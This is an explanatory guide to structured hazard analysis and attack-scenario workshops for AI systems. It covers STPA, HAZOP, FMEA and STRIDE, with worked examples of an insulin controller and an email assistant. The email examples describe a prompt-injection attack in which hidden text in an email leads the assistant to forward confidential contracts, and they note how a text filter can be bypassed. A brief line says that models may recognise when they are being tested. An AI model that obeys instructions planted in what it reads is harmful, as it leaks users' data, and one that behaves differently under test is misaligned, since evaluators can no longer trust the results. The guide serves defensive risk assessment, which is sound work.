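# Expert elicitation of hazards and attack scenarios for AI systems

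## What are hazards, attack scenarios and expert elicitation?

Expert elicitation of hazards means asking people with relevant knowledge how a technology could cause harm, usually before it goes into service. The elicitation is structured when the organisers decide in advance which questions the experts answer, in what order they discuss them, and how to combine their answers into one result. Usually, engineers, security specialists and people who know the place where the system will run meet in a workshop and produce a list of hazards, written accounts of attacks, or a set of probabilities.

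Most of the methods are older than AI. Quantified risk assessment developed in the nuclear and aerospace industries in the mid-twentieth century. Its landmark is the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. That study broke a reactor accident down into smaller events, assigned a probability to each and combined them into an estimate for the whole (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*). AI developers began using such methods late, so much of the evidence on how well the methods work comes from reactors, hospitals, factories and ordinary software.

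### The terms, on one example

Suppose a company connects a language model to its staff's mailboxes. The assistant reads incoming mail, summarises it and drafts replies. It can also open files on the company's drive and send messages by itself.

A loss is an outcome that is unacceptable to the people responsible for a system or affected by it. For the assistant, one loss could be a stranger receiving customers' private records. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if conditions around it turn unfavourable. The assistant is in a hazardous state whenever it has private records open and can write to outside addresses without a person's approval, even though on most days no loss follows. A vulnerability is a weakness that an accident can expose or an adversary can use. The assistant would have one if it could not reliably distinguish its user's instructions from instructions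 that somebody else had typed into an email.

An attack scenario puts these together in a written account of how an adversary with stated aims, knowledge and means could cause a loss. For example, a fraudster wants the company's contracts, knows from a job advertisement that the company uses the assistant, and has only an email account. The fraudster emails a question about an invoice, with a line of white text at the bottom telling the assistant to forward the latest contracts to another address. When an employee asks for a summary of the morning's mail, the assistant follows the hidden instruction and sends the contracts. The same hazard can also cause a loss without an adversary, if the assistant fills in the wrong address for a supplier and attaches the salary file.

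A red team attacks a system on its owner's behalf, and a blue team defends it. The red team would send white-type emails to a test copy of the assistant, while the blue team would build the filters and approval steps and watch the logs. Members of either team may take part in a workshop, but participants don't need a working attack. They can reason on paper, even about a system that nobody has built yet.

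The definition of hazard above comes from System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method that models a system as controllers, commands and feedback. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applies it to AI. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) defines a hazard more widely as the source of a risk, and Jackson and colleagues give a model's latent capabilities as an example. Skill at writing persuasive email is already a hazard under the wide definition, but under the STPA definition there is no hazard until some system puts that skill within a fraudster's reach. Two teams using different definitions will therefore produce different lists even if they agree on everything else. The STPA definition suits a workshop better because an engineer can act on a state of the system. For example, removing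 the assistant's permission to send mail without approval eliminates this hazard.

### Why ask experts at all?

Someone assessing the email assistant could look at past incidents or test results instead of asking experts for their opinions. Both are useful, but they cover only a limited part of what could go wrong.

A system that has not been deployed has no accident record, and Touzet and colleagues count the lack of historical data among the main reasons why the risks of advanced AI are so uncertain. Records from similar systems help a little. Jackson and colleagues, who held a workshop of 22 specialists on the subject, report several complaints about such records. Developers publicise their successes but not their failures. Entries often omit which tools or capabilities the AI system displayed. It is also hard to tell how much of an incident was due to the AI and how much to its users.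 The common databases of software vulnerabilities typically leave out AI's role, even when other sources confirm it.

Tests have a different limit, because somebody has to think of them. A tester who has never thought of white type will not try it, and the assistant will pass. Open-ended testing, in which testers explore without a fixed list of questions, loosens this limit, though the testers still choose where to look. A benchmark (a standard set of tasks with a score) can show that a model is able to do something, but it is a poor guide to how often anybody will use the ability, or with what result. Workshop participants added that models may recognise when they are being tested, that developers may tune for the score, and that many benchmarks have become too easy to separate one model from the next.

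Reactor and aircraft engineers can largely specify in advance how their machines can fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of general-purpose AI. The same model drafts letters, writes code and carries out tasks on the internet, and it can fail in ways that hide the error. Someone therefore has to imagine failures that have not been recorded and that no test yet covers, and people with experience of related systems seem best placed to do this.

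Expert judgement takes time and money, is open to ordinary human biases, and typically needs an experienced facilitator to keep it in order. A more awkward problem is that experts need data too. According to the same paper, they struggle to give informed answers without evaluations or real incidents to calibrate on. So when a company turns to experts because it lacks evidence, the experts are to some extent held back by the same lack.

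### Three products, and what it means for each to be right

A workshop can produce a list of hazards, a written scenario or a probability. Each can be wrong in its own way, though people often speak of a workshop's "accuracy" as if all three were the same.

A hazard list is correct if it includes all of the system's real hazards and nothing else. An engineer can check each entry but can't tell from the list alone whether any hazards are missing.

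An attack scenario is correct if each step could follow from the one before, given the adversary's knowledge and resources, even if the attack never happens. A red team can test this by attempting the attack on a copy of the system. If the contracts arrive at the wrong address, the scenario is possible, but a failed attempt shows only that this team did not manage it in the time it had. A possible scenario may still be irrelevant because any adversary would choose an easier attack.

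A probability is harder to judge. Suppose the experts give the white-type attack a 5% chance of succeeding within a year, and it doesn't succeed. That outcome is equally consistent with an estimate of 0.1% or 30%. Only a long run of estimates can show whether the experts are well calibrated, which means that about five of every hundred events to which they give a 5% chance happen.

The three depend on each other. Touzet and colleagues use a definition of risk that the risk analysts Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick proposed in 1981, as a triplet of what can happen, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. They argue that probabilities give no comprehensive picture without scenarios, and that scenarios alone do not help people compare dangers. Errors in one step also carry over to the next. Suppose the company calculates its yearly risk by multiplying each scenario's probability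 by its damage and adding up the results. A 5% chance of a leak costing €2 million contributes €100,000 to the total. A leak that nobody in the workshop thought of contributes nothing, whatever it would cost, and estimating the other probabilities more carefully will not correct the omission.

### Scoring an analysis

To score a list, an examiner needs an answer key that sets out the hazards or vulnerabilities a good analysis should contain.

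Suppose a team studies the email assistant and lists 12 hazards. The answer key has 20, and 9 of the team's 12 are among them. Precision is the share of the team's entries that are correct, 9 out of 12, or 75%. Recall is the share of the key that the team found, 9 out of 20, or 45%. Raising one often lowers the other. A team that wrote down everything it could think of might list 60 hazards and catch 18 of the 20, for a recall of 90% and a precision of 30%. In safety work recall usually matters more, since a false hazard wastes someone's afternoon, while a missed one may lead to an actual loss. But the long list contains 42 false entries, and an engineer who has struck out 30 of them may not read the rest carefully.

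Reliability is the extent to which a method gives the same result when different people use it, or the same people use it again. Suppose a second team also lists 12 hazards, 9 of them correct. Its scores are identical to the first team's, but if the two sets of correct answers share only 4 hazards, the company would learn about largely different hazards depending on which team it hired. Hiring both would have given it 9 + 9 − 4 = 14 correct hazards, a recall of 70%. If the two lists instead agree on every entry, reliability is perfect, but both teams have missed the same 11 hazards.

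Agreement therefore doesn't prove validity, which is the extent to which an analysis captures what it is supposed to capture, here the hazards that the system really has. Recall and precision measure validity only as well as the answer key allows. Suppose the assistant really has 40 hazards, but the answer key lists only 20, and the first team's three "false" entries are real hazards missing from the key. The team's true precision is then 100%, rather than the examiner's 75%, and its true recall is 12 out of 40, or 30%, rather than 45%. Nobody has the full list of hazards for a new system, which is why the workshop is needed.

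### Using a method and testing a method

A company that uses a method on its own assistant wants the assistant to be safe, so it welcomes anything the experts know. An engineer who read about white-type attacks last week should mention them at the start. It doesn't matter whether the hazard reached the list through the method, a news story or a colleague's anecdote.

A researcher testing the method wants to know whether the procedure leads people to hazards they would otherwise have missed. What the engineer had already read helps the company but undermines this test. She would have listed the white-type attack with any method or none, so its appearance on her list provides little evidence about the procedure.

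A report that a method was used successfully is easy to mistake for a successful test of the method. Suppose a team applies a method to a system it knows well, finds serious hazards and publishes the list. The list is good evidence that the hazards exist, but it doesn't show how much of the finding was due to the method and how much to the team.

### Requirements and practice at AI developers

For *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*, Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022) interviewed eight practitioners and instructors, who said that formal hazard analysis was mainly done in regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. Teams elsewhere often skipped it because it was slow and because an organisation that looks for hazards may later be held responsible for them. Those who did the analysis tracked it in spreadsheets. The sample was small. The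 researchers had approached 37 people and suspected that the subject was too sensitive for some.

The European Commission published a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Following it is one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers the most advanced models, commits signatories to write scenarios for each systemic risk they identify, use those scenarios to model the risk, and estimate the probability and severity of harm. The number of scenarios and their level of detail need only be "appropriate". Expert interviews and panels are one of eight suggested ways to gather information, alongside web searches and market analyses, so a company could follow the chapter without holding a workshop. The estimate can be a word such as "moderate" instead of a number. Signatories also commit to using methods that are at least state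 of the art, but Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what the state of the art in AI risk modelling is.

The companies' own frameworks are similarly flexible. Developers generally speak of threat modelling, which Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes as the systematic anticipation of how threat actors might use frontier AI to cause harm. The adversary is often someone who uses the model against third parties, whereas the fraudster above attacked the assistant itself. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* (April 2026) comes closest to the workshop described here, because Meta derives its threat scenarios from exercises with internal experts and, "where appropriate", external ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months, with its threat models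 and its criteria for choosing them. Internal experts draft the report, and Anthropic "usually" seeks outside feedback. A full external review is compulsory only in certain cases, such as when a report on a highly capable model is too heavily redacted for an outsider to judge its conclusions.

Google and OpenAI use scenarios to decide what to test. According to Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company has developed specific scenarios in four areas of risk, including cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, and it designs its evaluations to test the threats that its threat modelling has identified. OpenAI does the same under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026). An attack that nobody wrote down may therefore go untested, so clean test results are weaker evidence that the threat model is complete than they appear.

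The public documents have contained little information about how the experts arrive at the scenarios. Mylius found in 2025 that developers mentioned workshops and exercises with experts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. OpenAI now refers to "a variety of structured processes" for identifying them but does not name any.

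## How does a workshop turn a system diagram into a list of hazards?

Researchers who run hazard workshops for AI have borrowed mainly from three older procedures: system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). In each, the group divides the system into pieces and asks the same short list of questions about each piece. The pieces are the commands that one part of the system gives another in STPA, quantities such as a flow or a sensor reading in HAZOP, and components in FMEA.

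### Before the meeting

Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook is the usual guide to STPA, recommend a small team with different specialities, such as software, operations and maintenance. A rough first diagram of the system helps in choosing the members because it shows what knowledge the team will need. Temperament also matters, because the designers, who know the system best, may take the analysis as criticism and argue that a failure is impossible or that they have already dealt with it. Outsiders are less likely to be defensive, though they know less about the system. Testers make good members because their job is to question specifications.

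The facilitator has to know the method but doesn't need to know the system. Leveson and Thomas describe a factory project in which the facilitator was a master's student with little knowledge of the automated production process. The other seven members were leading specialists who knew nothing about STPA. The whole group met twice, for less than three hours each time. At the first meeting, the student taught the method, and the group agreed on losses, hazards and a draft diagram. Most of the analysis took place between the meetings, when the student worked out the details with one specialist or a few at a time. At the second meeting, the group checked the findings and discussed remedies.

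A group that has only one day needs more preparation. *Experience with the use of Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Hazard Identification* (Hansen, 2018) describes a one-day workshop at the Norwegian railway company Bane NOR. The preparation included a description of the system, an illustration of how it operates, a diagram simplified for the meeting, a list of guide words, and Bane NOR's list of the worst events it wants to prevent. Participants who have seen this material beforehand can spend the day correcting the diagram instead of learning it.

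The note-taker at such a meeting fills in a form rather than writing minutes. The railway form had a column for each stage of the reasoning, from the person responsible for an action to the safeguards against it going wrong. It also recorded which organisation had raised each point, so readers could see whose knowledge an entry came from.

### Four steps on an insulin controller

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) applies STPA to an artificial pancreas being researched in Canada, as one of three case studies. An artificial pancreas automates insulin dosing for people with diabetes, using a glucose monitor, a pump and a program that sets the dose. Insulin lowers blood glucose, so too little leaves it high and too much can bring it down to a dangerous level. In the Canadian version, the program (the agent) uses reinforcement learning, which means it learns by trial and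 error which doses earn a high score. Rismani did the analysis in regular meetings with two reinforcement learning specialists from February to August 2023, but a workshop would follow the same steps.

The team first identifies possible losses by asking who has a stake in the system and what each stakeholder values. Rismani and colleagues listed ten stakeholders, from the patient and the main caregiver to the sensor manufacturer and the provincial government that might subsidise the device. They arrived at four losses: death or injury, a lower quality of life, lost efficiency, and lost money. The team then looks for hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to these losses. Rismani and colleagues identified two. In H1, the device gives the patient a larger dose than needed at that time, and in H2 it gives a smaller one.

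Leveson and Thomas would count a broken glucose monitor as a cause of a hazard, so it is not on this list. They warn that a team that names components at this stage easily overlooks less obvious causes later. They also advise keeping the list to about seven to ten hazards and avoiding the word "unsafe" in it, since the list is supposed to define that word.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram in which downward arrows show commands and upward arrows show feedback. In the insulin diagram, the agent tells the pump how much insulin to deliver and when. The pump delivers it to the patient, and the monitor measures the patient's glucose and sends the reading to the agent. Rismani and colleagues treated all four of these as control actions, although a reading normally counts as feedback. According to Leveson and Thomas, such mix-ups seldom change the result, because the team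 also examines feedback in the last step.

The diagram can already expose a flaw. Here, no arrow runs directly from the patient to the agent or the pump, so a patient who is about to go for a run and will need less insulin cannot tell the device.

In the third step, the team considers four ways each command could lead to a hazard. The controller may fail to give the command, give it wrongly, give it at the wrong time, or continue it for the wrong length of time. The table shows two of the commands. Asterisks mark entries that follow examples from Rismani and colleagues, while the circumstances and the other entries are illustrations.

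| Command | Not given | Given wrongly | Too early or too late | Stopped too soon or kept up too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent sets the dose | Agent sets no dose while glucose is rising after a meal (H2) | Agent sets too large a dose while glucose is already falling (H1)* | Agent sets the dose long after the meal, when glucose is already high (H2)* | Not applicable, because the dose is a single number |
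| Pump delivers the insulin | Pump does not deliver the dose that the agent has set (H2)* | Pump delivers a dose that the agent has not set (H1) | Pump delivers a mealtime dose hours late, when glucose is low again (H1, H2)* | Pump keeps running after it has delivered the full dose (H1) |

Each entry has to include the circumstances that make the action hazardous. "Agent sets a large dose" is not enough, because a large dose is appropriate after a large meal. Leveson and Thomas add that these must be the actual circumstances, not what the controller believes. If the agent's estimate of glucose is high but glucose is actually falling, participants should write that it is falling. They look at why the agent is wrong in the next step.

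Rismani and colleagues found 17 unsafe control actions in this part of the system. The step ends when the team has considered every command under every column. Leveson and Thomas write that the four columns are provably complete, so every unsafe command belongs in one of them. But the team still has to think of the circumstances, such as a meal, a run or a night's sleep, that make a particular command dangerous, so it can fill in the whole table and still miss unsafe commands.

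In the fourth step, the team works backwards from each entry to its possible causes, which are called loss scenarios. If the agent sets too large a dose while glucose is falling, the computer may have failed, the agent may have learned a bad rule for choosing doses, or it may be wrong about the patient's condition. For example, the monitor may take readings less often than the agent expects, so that the agent acts on a value from before the fall. The team also looks for correct commands that are carried out incorrectly, as when the agent sets the right dose but a damaged tube leaks half of it. Rismani and colleagues identified seven loss scenarios, including a badly designed reward, a broken monitor and a pump whose output doesn't match the agent's instructions. To cover deliberate attacks, as STPA-Sec does, the team also asks how an adversary could cause the same false reading or block the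 same command.

The engineers then use the scenarios to write requirements. For the slow monitor, they might specify that the agent must never raise a dose based on a reading older than a set number of minutes.

All 17 unsafe control actions were technical malfunctions, and none directly concerned social or ethical risks, partly because of where the analysts had drawn the system's boundary. When they instead drew it around patient care, including the physician and the caregiver, they found that a physician might prescribe the device to an unsuitable patient and that a caregiver might fail to step in. Readers of a hazard list should therefore ask to see the diagram too, because the team is unlikely to have looked for hazards outside it.

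### The same controller with HAZOP and FMEA

A HAZOP team picks a part of the system and a quantity or property that matters there, then combines that quantity or property with guide words such as MORE, LESS, LATE, REVERSE and AS WELL AS. Each combination suggests a deviation from what the designers intended. The team then notes possible causes, consequences, existing safeguards and recommendations. In *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, Chambers (2025), a scientist at Britain's Health and Safety Executive, adds guide words for AI, including "Misinterpretation", "Overconfidence" and "Drift", and illustrates them with a self-driving factory vehicle. In one example, the vehicle mistakes a reflective floor for open space and hits a person or a wall.

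On the insulin controller, three rows might look like this (the entries are illustrations):

| Quantity | Guide word | Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin in the body | AS WELL AS | The patient receives insulin from a second source | The patient sees a high reading and injects by hand | Glucose falls too low |
| Glucose reading | MISINTERPRETATION | The agent takes a false low reading for a real one | The patient is lying on the sensor | The agent withholds insulin that the patient needs |
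| Response to insulin | DRIFT | A dose lowers glucose more than it did during training | The patient has lost weight | The device gives too much, day after day |

The first row would probably be missing from the STPA table above. The patient gives no commands in that diagram, so nobody would have had a reason to ask about an injection by hand. An analyst could have drawn the patient as a second controller, but the guide word AS WELL AS prompts a group to consider the idea even if the diagram is poor. The drift row is also hard to find from a list of commands, because the agent keeps doing exactly what it learned to do.

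A workshop needs discussion as well as guide words. In *Identifying Ethical Hazards in Safety-Critical Systems*, Menon and Rainer (2025) adapted HAZOP to ethical hazards and tried it with five people on an assistive robot. The group ran out of time before it had combined every guide word with every function and characteristic of the robot, but it still found hazards that the usual lists lack, such as the erosion of a user's confidence. All five participants thought the discussion after the guide words was the most useful part, so Menon and Rainer suggest that the facilitator stop leading towards the end and take notes instead. Participants also believed they would have missed some of the hazards without the method, but no second group worked without it for comparison.

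An FMEA team starts from a list of parts and asks how each could fail, why, and with what effect. For the insulin controller, it would list a flat battery, a blocked tube and a sensor that comes unstuck. An STPA team gets to such faults only in the last step, when it looks for causes, and it may group them together as "pump failure". A maintenance engineer who wants to know which parts to inspect will find the FMEA more useful.

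In a variant called FMECA (the C stands for criticality), many teams also score each failure. They rate how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect, usually from 1 to 10, and multiply the three ratings to get a priority number. If a blocked tube scores 8 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 3 for detection, its priority number is 96.

Chambers's example table for the factory vehicle shows how this arithmetic can rank a less severe hazard above a more severe one. An attack on the collision-avoidance sensors has the maximum severity but a low occurrence score, and scores 10 × 2 × 8 = 160 for severity, occurrence and detection. A route-planning failure, which mostly causes delays and erratic movement, scores 7 × 4 × 6 = 168, so a team working down the list would deal with it first. The attack's low occurrence score is also doubtful, since an adversary decides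 how often to attack and may do so more often once the attack works.

FMEA is weakest at finding accidents in which no part fails. Leveson and Thomas give the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft with sensors on its legs to detect landing. Engineers knew the sensors would give a false signal when the legs unfolded, but nobody had put this in the software requirements. The software treated the signal as a touchdown and switched off the engines 40 metres above the surface. Similarly, the monitor, the agent and the pump can all meet their specifications and still give an overdose to a patient whose habits differ from those in the training data.

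### The railway workshop: from 45 entries to 8

Bane NOR was developing a system with a smartphone app to protect people who work on the tracks, and participants in the Norwegian workshop examined one of its functions. Before work begins, a safety guard calls the train dispatcher, who blocks the line. The guard then scans and secures the work area. Technical experts from Bane NOR, risk analysts from the company Safetec and STPA specialists from the institute IFE went through this function loop by loop, using eight guide words.

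The group identified 45 unsafe control actions according to Hansen's slides, or 44 according to *SafeT-Next Generation Safety Assessment Framework for Railway*, the thesis on the same workshop. They then noted the safeguards against each. For example, if the guard does not call the dispatcher, nobody can secure the area, because the system stays locked until the call. If the guard's data connection drops during the call, a planned feature will prevent the guard from continuing. After the group considered all existing and planned safeguards, 8 unsafe control actions remained. One was that the guard might call before arriving at the work area.

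A list of 8 is easier to act on than a list of 45, but Leveson and Thomas object to this kind of filtering. They regard STPA as a worst-case analysis, in which a team may not leave out an unsafe control action just because a safeguard exists. The safeguard may fail, and at Bane NOR some were only planned. It seems best to keep all 45 in the table with their safeguards beside them, as the railway form allows, and to use the 8 to decide what to work on next. If the company later dropped a planned feature, the engineers could see which of the other 37 entries had depended on it.

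Bane NOR's project had already held HAZOP and FMECA workshops on the system, and Hansen compared their results with the STPA group's for the function that group had studied. The 4 hazards from the HAZOP corresponded to 9 of the STPA group's unsafe control actions, and the 8 failure modes from the FMECA corresponded to 14. The thesis concludes that STPA identified more and therefore has an advantage for complex systems.

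The comparison only weakly supports that conclusion, and Hansen's slides list several of the reasons. One HAZOP hazard could correspond to two or more unsafe control actions, so some of the difference comes from dividing the same problem into smaller parts. The STPA workshop also took place last, and some of its members had attended the earlier ones. They already knew what the other methods had found, which may explain some of the extra entries.

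Each of the older methods also produced one item that had no match in the STPA results. The STPA group may have removed these items because a safeguard existed, or it may have missed them. Either way, the result does not quite fit Leveson and Thomas's claim that, in every comparison they knew of, STPA found everything the older methods found and more.

### What changes for AI

Rismani and colleagues turned their case studies into a guideline called PHASE (Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems). It keeps the four steps of STPA and changes what analysts look for in each.

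The list of losses expands beyond deaths and damage to include poor performance and social harms, such as loss of privacy or, for image generators, loss of diversity. Analysts draw the boundary around the process of developing or using a model rather than the model itself, because developers control the data and the design but not what the model learns.

The control diagram has to reflect the rules for using a program, because the same software can have different hazards under different rules. Another of the case studies concerned a program that warns physicians of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature infants. If physicians may ignore the alarm, it is feedback and they are in control. If the hospital requires them to follow it, the program goes above them in the diagram, and the analysts have to ask what happens when it gives a bad command.

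In PHASE, analysts look for unsafe control actions by teams as well as machines. The third case study, on text-to-image programs, identified 22 unsafe control actions in the preparation of training data alone. Several involved no technical fault. For example, the team responsible for safety guidelines might deliver its filtering requirements too late, and the product team would then go ahead with outdated filters. The fourth step also includes scenarios in which retraining, an update or a new use changes what the system can do but the safeguards stay the same, which rarely happens with a fixed machine.

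These are sensible additions, though the evidence for them is limited. Rismani led all three analyses, checked the results against the literature and with specialists, and tried the guideline out on students. This work shows that people can carry out the steps, but not how many of the hazards they would have listed without PHASE. Rismani and colleagues acknowledge that analysts can leave the social side out of their diagrams, and that collaboration between people is hard to describe as commands and feedback.

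PHASE also requires someone who can draw the diagram, which was already difficult for the image generator. "Use of the demo" was too vague a boundary, so the analysts narrowed it to a filmmaker preparing a video for a client. A developer releasing a general-purpose model cannot draw a diagram for every use that customers will find.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) begins with the properties of the AI system instead. It sorts these "aspects" into four categories. Capabilities are what the system can do, and domain knowledge covers fields such as biology or computer security. Affordances are the inputs, tools and surroundings that let the system act, and impact domains are the areas of life where harm could occur. Four more levels below the categories narrow down to individual hazards. The assessors go through the aspects one at a time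 and use broad bands to estimate the likelihood and severity of what they find.

Three exercises help them to find hazards under each heading. The email assistant from the previous section can serve as an illustration:

- In bottleneck analysis, assessors hold everything else fixed and imagine one aspect at the highest level that is plausible for the system. If the assistant wrote as persuasively as the best fraudster but had no new permissions, what harm would become possible?
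- In competence-incompetence analysis, they look for harm from success as well as from failure. The assistant could write a perfect fraudulent letter for a dishonest employee, or it could send the salary file to the wrong person.
- In interaction analysis, they combine aspects. Knowledge of computer security may be fairly harmless in an assistant that only writes text, but not in one that can also run programs on the company's network.

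Most of this uses the wide definition of a hazard, which includes capabilities. Jackson and colleagues say the approach covers the hazard space systematically, unlike methods that start from preselected scenarios or commonly discussed attacks. Wisakanto and colleagues are more cautious about their own framework. They say that nobody can list all the ways AI could cause harm, and that the ready-made hazards at the lowest level are only examples, which assessors must supplement for the system they are assessing. So the coverage applies only to the headings, much as the proof about STPA applied only to its four columns.

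Covering this much ground means examining each part in less detail. Wisakanto and colleagues accept this openly, preferring "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one. An assessor may learn that the assistant's permission to send mail deserves attention, but not which command would send out the contracts or in which circumstances. A developer could use the aspects to decide which products or functions need a closer look, then analyse those with STPA.

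### Is there time for this?

Software companies may release a new version every few weeks. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) reports two common objections to hazard analysis in this setting, that it takes too much time and paperwork and that it needs experienced safety engineers, whom most software teams lack.

Leveson and Thomas reply that, according to users, STPA takes two or three orders of magnitude less time and resources than traditional methods, though they admit that they have little carefully collected data. The claim is hard to believe as it stands. Their factory project took about 300 person-hours over three weeks. If that was a hundredth of the usual effort, a traditional analysis of the same production process would have taken 30,000 person-hours, or about 18 years of one person's work.

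In their breakdown of another industrial project, most of the time went into learning how the system worked, and about a quarter into answering technical "what if" questions that nobody had considered. Learning STPA and following its steps took a relatively small share. A team that already understands its system would therefore need much less time than an outside assessor.

A smaller scope also saves time. The railway group examined one function, and PHASE recommends a first diagram with only three or four controllers and controlled processes and four or five commands. For the image generator, Rismani spent 10 to 12 hours on each of three parts of the system, or 30 to 36 hours in total, not counting the eight interviews and 15-person workshop used to gather the information.

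Hong and colleagues go further and use a language model to do much of the listing. For an assistant that recommends hiking trails, they used the model to help list 20 stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, then merged the hazards into 50. Analysing the losses for hazards with the model took a few minutes and cost less than $2. Some of the results were useful, such as the hazard that the assistant might send hikers into ecologically sensitive areas.

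But someone has to read all these hazards. At half a minute each, the 1,159 hazards would take almost ten hours, nearly as long as Rismani needed for a whole part of the image generator. Even the merged list is at least five times as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend. The model also helped to propose 10 to 15 safeguards per hazard, which would make 500 to 750 proposals for the full merged list. Hong and colleagues pursued only three of the hazards, and their paper argues for an approach and does not measure the total time saved. Whether the entries are good enough is a separate question about using language models in place of experts.

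Repeating the analysis for each new version should take less work than doing it the first time. Because STPA links every scenario to a command and every command to a hazard, a team can see which entries a change affects. If engineers retrain the insulin agent, the losses, the hazards and most of the diagram stay the same, and the team can concentrate on new reasons why the agent might choose a wrong dose. But it is hard to notice that a review is due, because the patient's body can change without a new software version. Chambers warns that both periodic reviews and reviews after a set trigger can miss risks that shift over time.

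## How does a workshop write attack scenarios?

The tables in the previous section show how a system can reach a dangerous state by accident. An attack scenario adds an adversary who wants to cause that state, so the experts have to consider a person's aims and choices as well as faults. A glucose monitor breaks at a random moment, but an adversary can wait until a false reading will do the most damage, and can try another way in if a defence stops the first attempt.

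### What a usable scenario contains

"Somebody could hack the assistant" is too vague to be of use, because a red team wouldn't know what to try and a blue team wouldn't know what to build. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2017), in *Security Engineering*, a report for the US Department of Defense, use a template with seven entries: the attacker, the purpose, the target, the action, its result, the severity of that result and the general type of threat. The account of the action should also reflect the attacker's skills and resources. It helps to add what the attacker knows and can reach at the start, and which defence ought to stop the attack. For the fraudster and the email assistant from the first section, the record might look like this (the entries are illustrations):

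| Entry | Email assistant |
|---|---|
| Adversary and aim | A fraudster who wants the company's contracts |
| Knowledge | Has read in a job advertisement that the company uses the assistant, but doesn't know its settings |
| Access | An ordinary email account |
| Steps | The fraudster sends a question about an invoice with a hidden instruction. An employee asks for a summary of the mail. The assistant follows the instruction and forwards the contracts |
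| Loss and severity | A stranger obtains confidential contracts (high) |
| Type of threat | Disclosure of information |
| Expected defence | A filter removes invisible text, and a person approves every message to a new address |

A red team needs the rows on knowledge and access, since an attack that relied on an administrator's password would test a different scenario. The last row lets the blue team check each defence against the steps. The filter stops only invisible text, so a fraudster can get past it by writing the same instruction in ordinary black type. The employee may never notice, because people use such an assistant to avoid reading their mail in full. The approval step works against both versions if the person looks before clicking.

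Horowitz and colleagues also explain how a group can produce such records. The group includes users or buyers of the system, its engineers, and security specialists. They receive a pack of cards about the human impact of an attack and the adversary's motivations, resources and methods. They sort the cards by relevance and risk, then write down what an attack could affect, who might attack and how. They keep unlikely or illogical ideas at this stage. Next, they describe each adversary as a person with a role, goals and skills. They drop adversaries who seem unlikely or for whom they can find no realistic attack, and work out the details for the rest.

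The pruning saves time, but it can remove a real adversary because no participant knows the right attack. Horowitz and colleagues had not yet measured how often this happens. They suggest comparing the discarded ideas with a list of real threats.

### Three places to start

A group with an empty template still has to decide where to look for attacks. It can start from the losses it fears, the parts of the system, or attacks others have already recorded.

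A workshop using STPA-Sec starts by identifying losses. *Systems thinking for safety and security* (Young and Leveson, 2013) introduced the method and argues that security specialists and safety engineers share the task of preventing losses. The group follows the steps of ordinary STPA and considers the adversary only in the last step, when it searches for causes.

For the email assistant, one unsafe command is sending a file to an address that the user did not choose. A hidden instruction, a stolen password or a dishonest colleague could cause it. Requiring a second person to approve new addresses would hinder all three, and probably some attackers the group never thought of. This is the main advantage of starting with losses, because a company has only a few losses to worry about but can't list everyone who might attack it. Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, take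 the same approach to protecting an AI data centre against a hostile state. They settle goals and losses first and use them to guide the design, whereas a group that starts with threats tends to end up assessing a design that already exists.

Bringing the adversary in late can leave gaps in the analysis. *Data-Flow-Based Extension of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)* (Yu, Wagner and Luo, 2020) collects other researchers' complaints that the method gives little guidance on deliberate attacks and leaves out exchanges of data that do not directly control anything. Breaches of confidentiality are therefore easy to miss. If the email assistant kept a copy of every summary in a log that a supplier's support staff could read, customers' records would leak without any unsafe command.

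Yu and colleagues redraw the diagram to show functions and the data that go in and out of them. For each function, the analyst asks what happens if it does not run, runs under the wrong conditions or misses its time limit. They applied both their version and the original STPA-Sec to a system that unlocks a car from a phone over Bluetooth, and concluded that theirs finds more information-related problems. They carried out both analyses themselves, so their expectations may have influenced the result.

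STRIDE, a method from Microsoft, starts with the parts of a diagram. Its name is an acronym for six types of threat. The questions in the table are examples.

| Type of threat | Meaning | A question about the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Pretending to be somebody else | Can a stranger write to it as the finance director? |
| Tampering | Changing data or programs without permission | Can somebody alter a contract before the assistant summarises it? |
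| Repudiation | Denying an action afterwards | Can an employee claim that the assistant sent a message by itself? |
| Information disclosure | Revealing data to the wrong people | Can it quote one customer's record to another? |
| Denial of service | Making a system unavailable | Can a flood of mail stop it from working? |
| Elevation of privilege | Gaining rights that one should not have | Can a sender make it open files that only staff may open? |

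Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues (2019) explain the procedure in *Finding Security Threats That Matter*. The team draws a data flow diagram of the programs, their data stores, the people and systems outside, and the data moving between them. The diagram also marks trust boundaries, where data passes between parts with different levels of trust. The team then goes through the elements one by one, using a standard table to see which of the six threat types to consider for each. For an outside person, for example, these are spoofing and repudiation. The team uses published examples of each threat for ideas. After covering the whole diagram, it ranks the threats by likelihood and impact.

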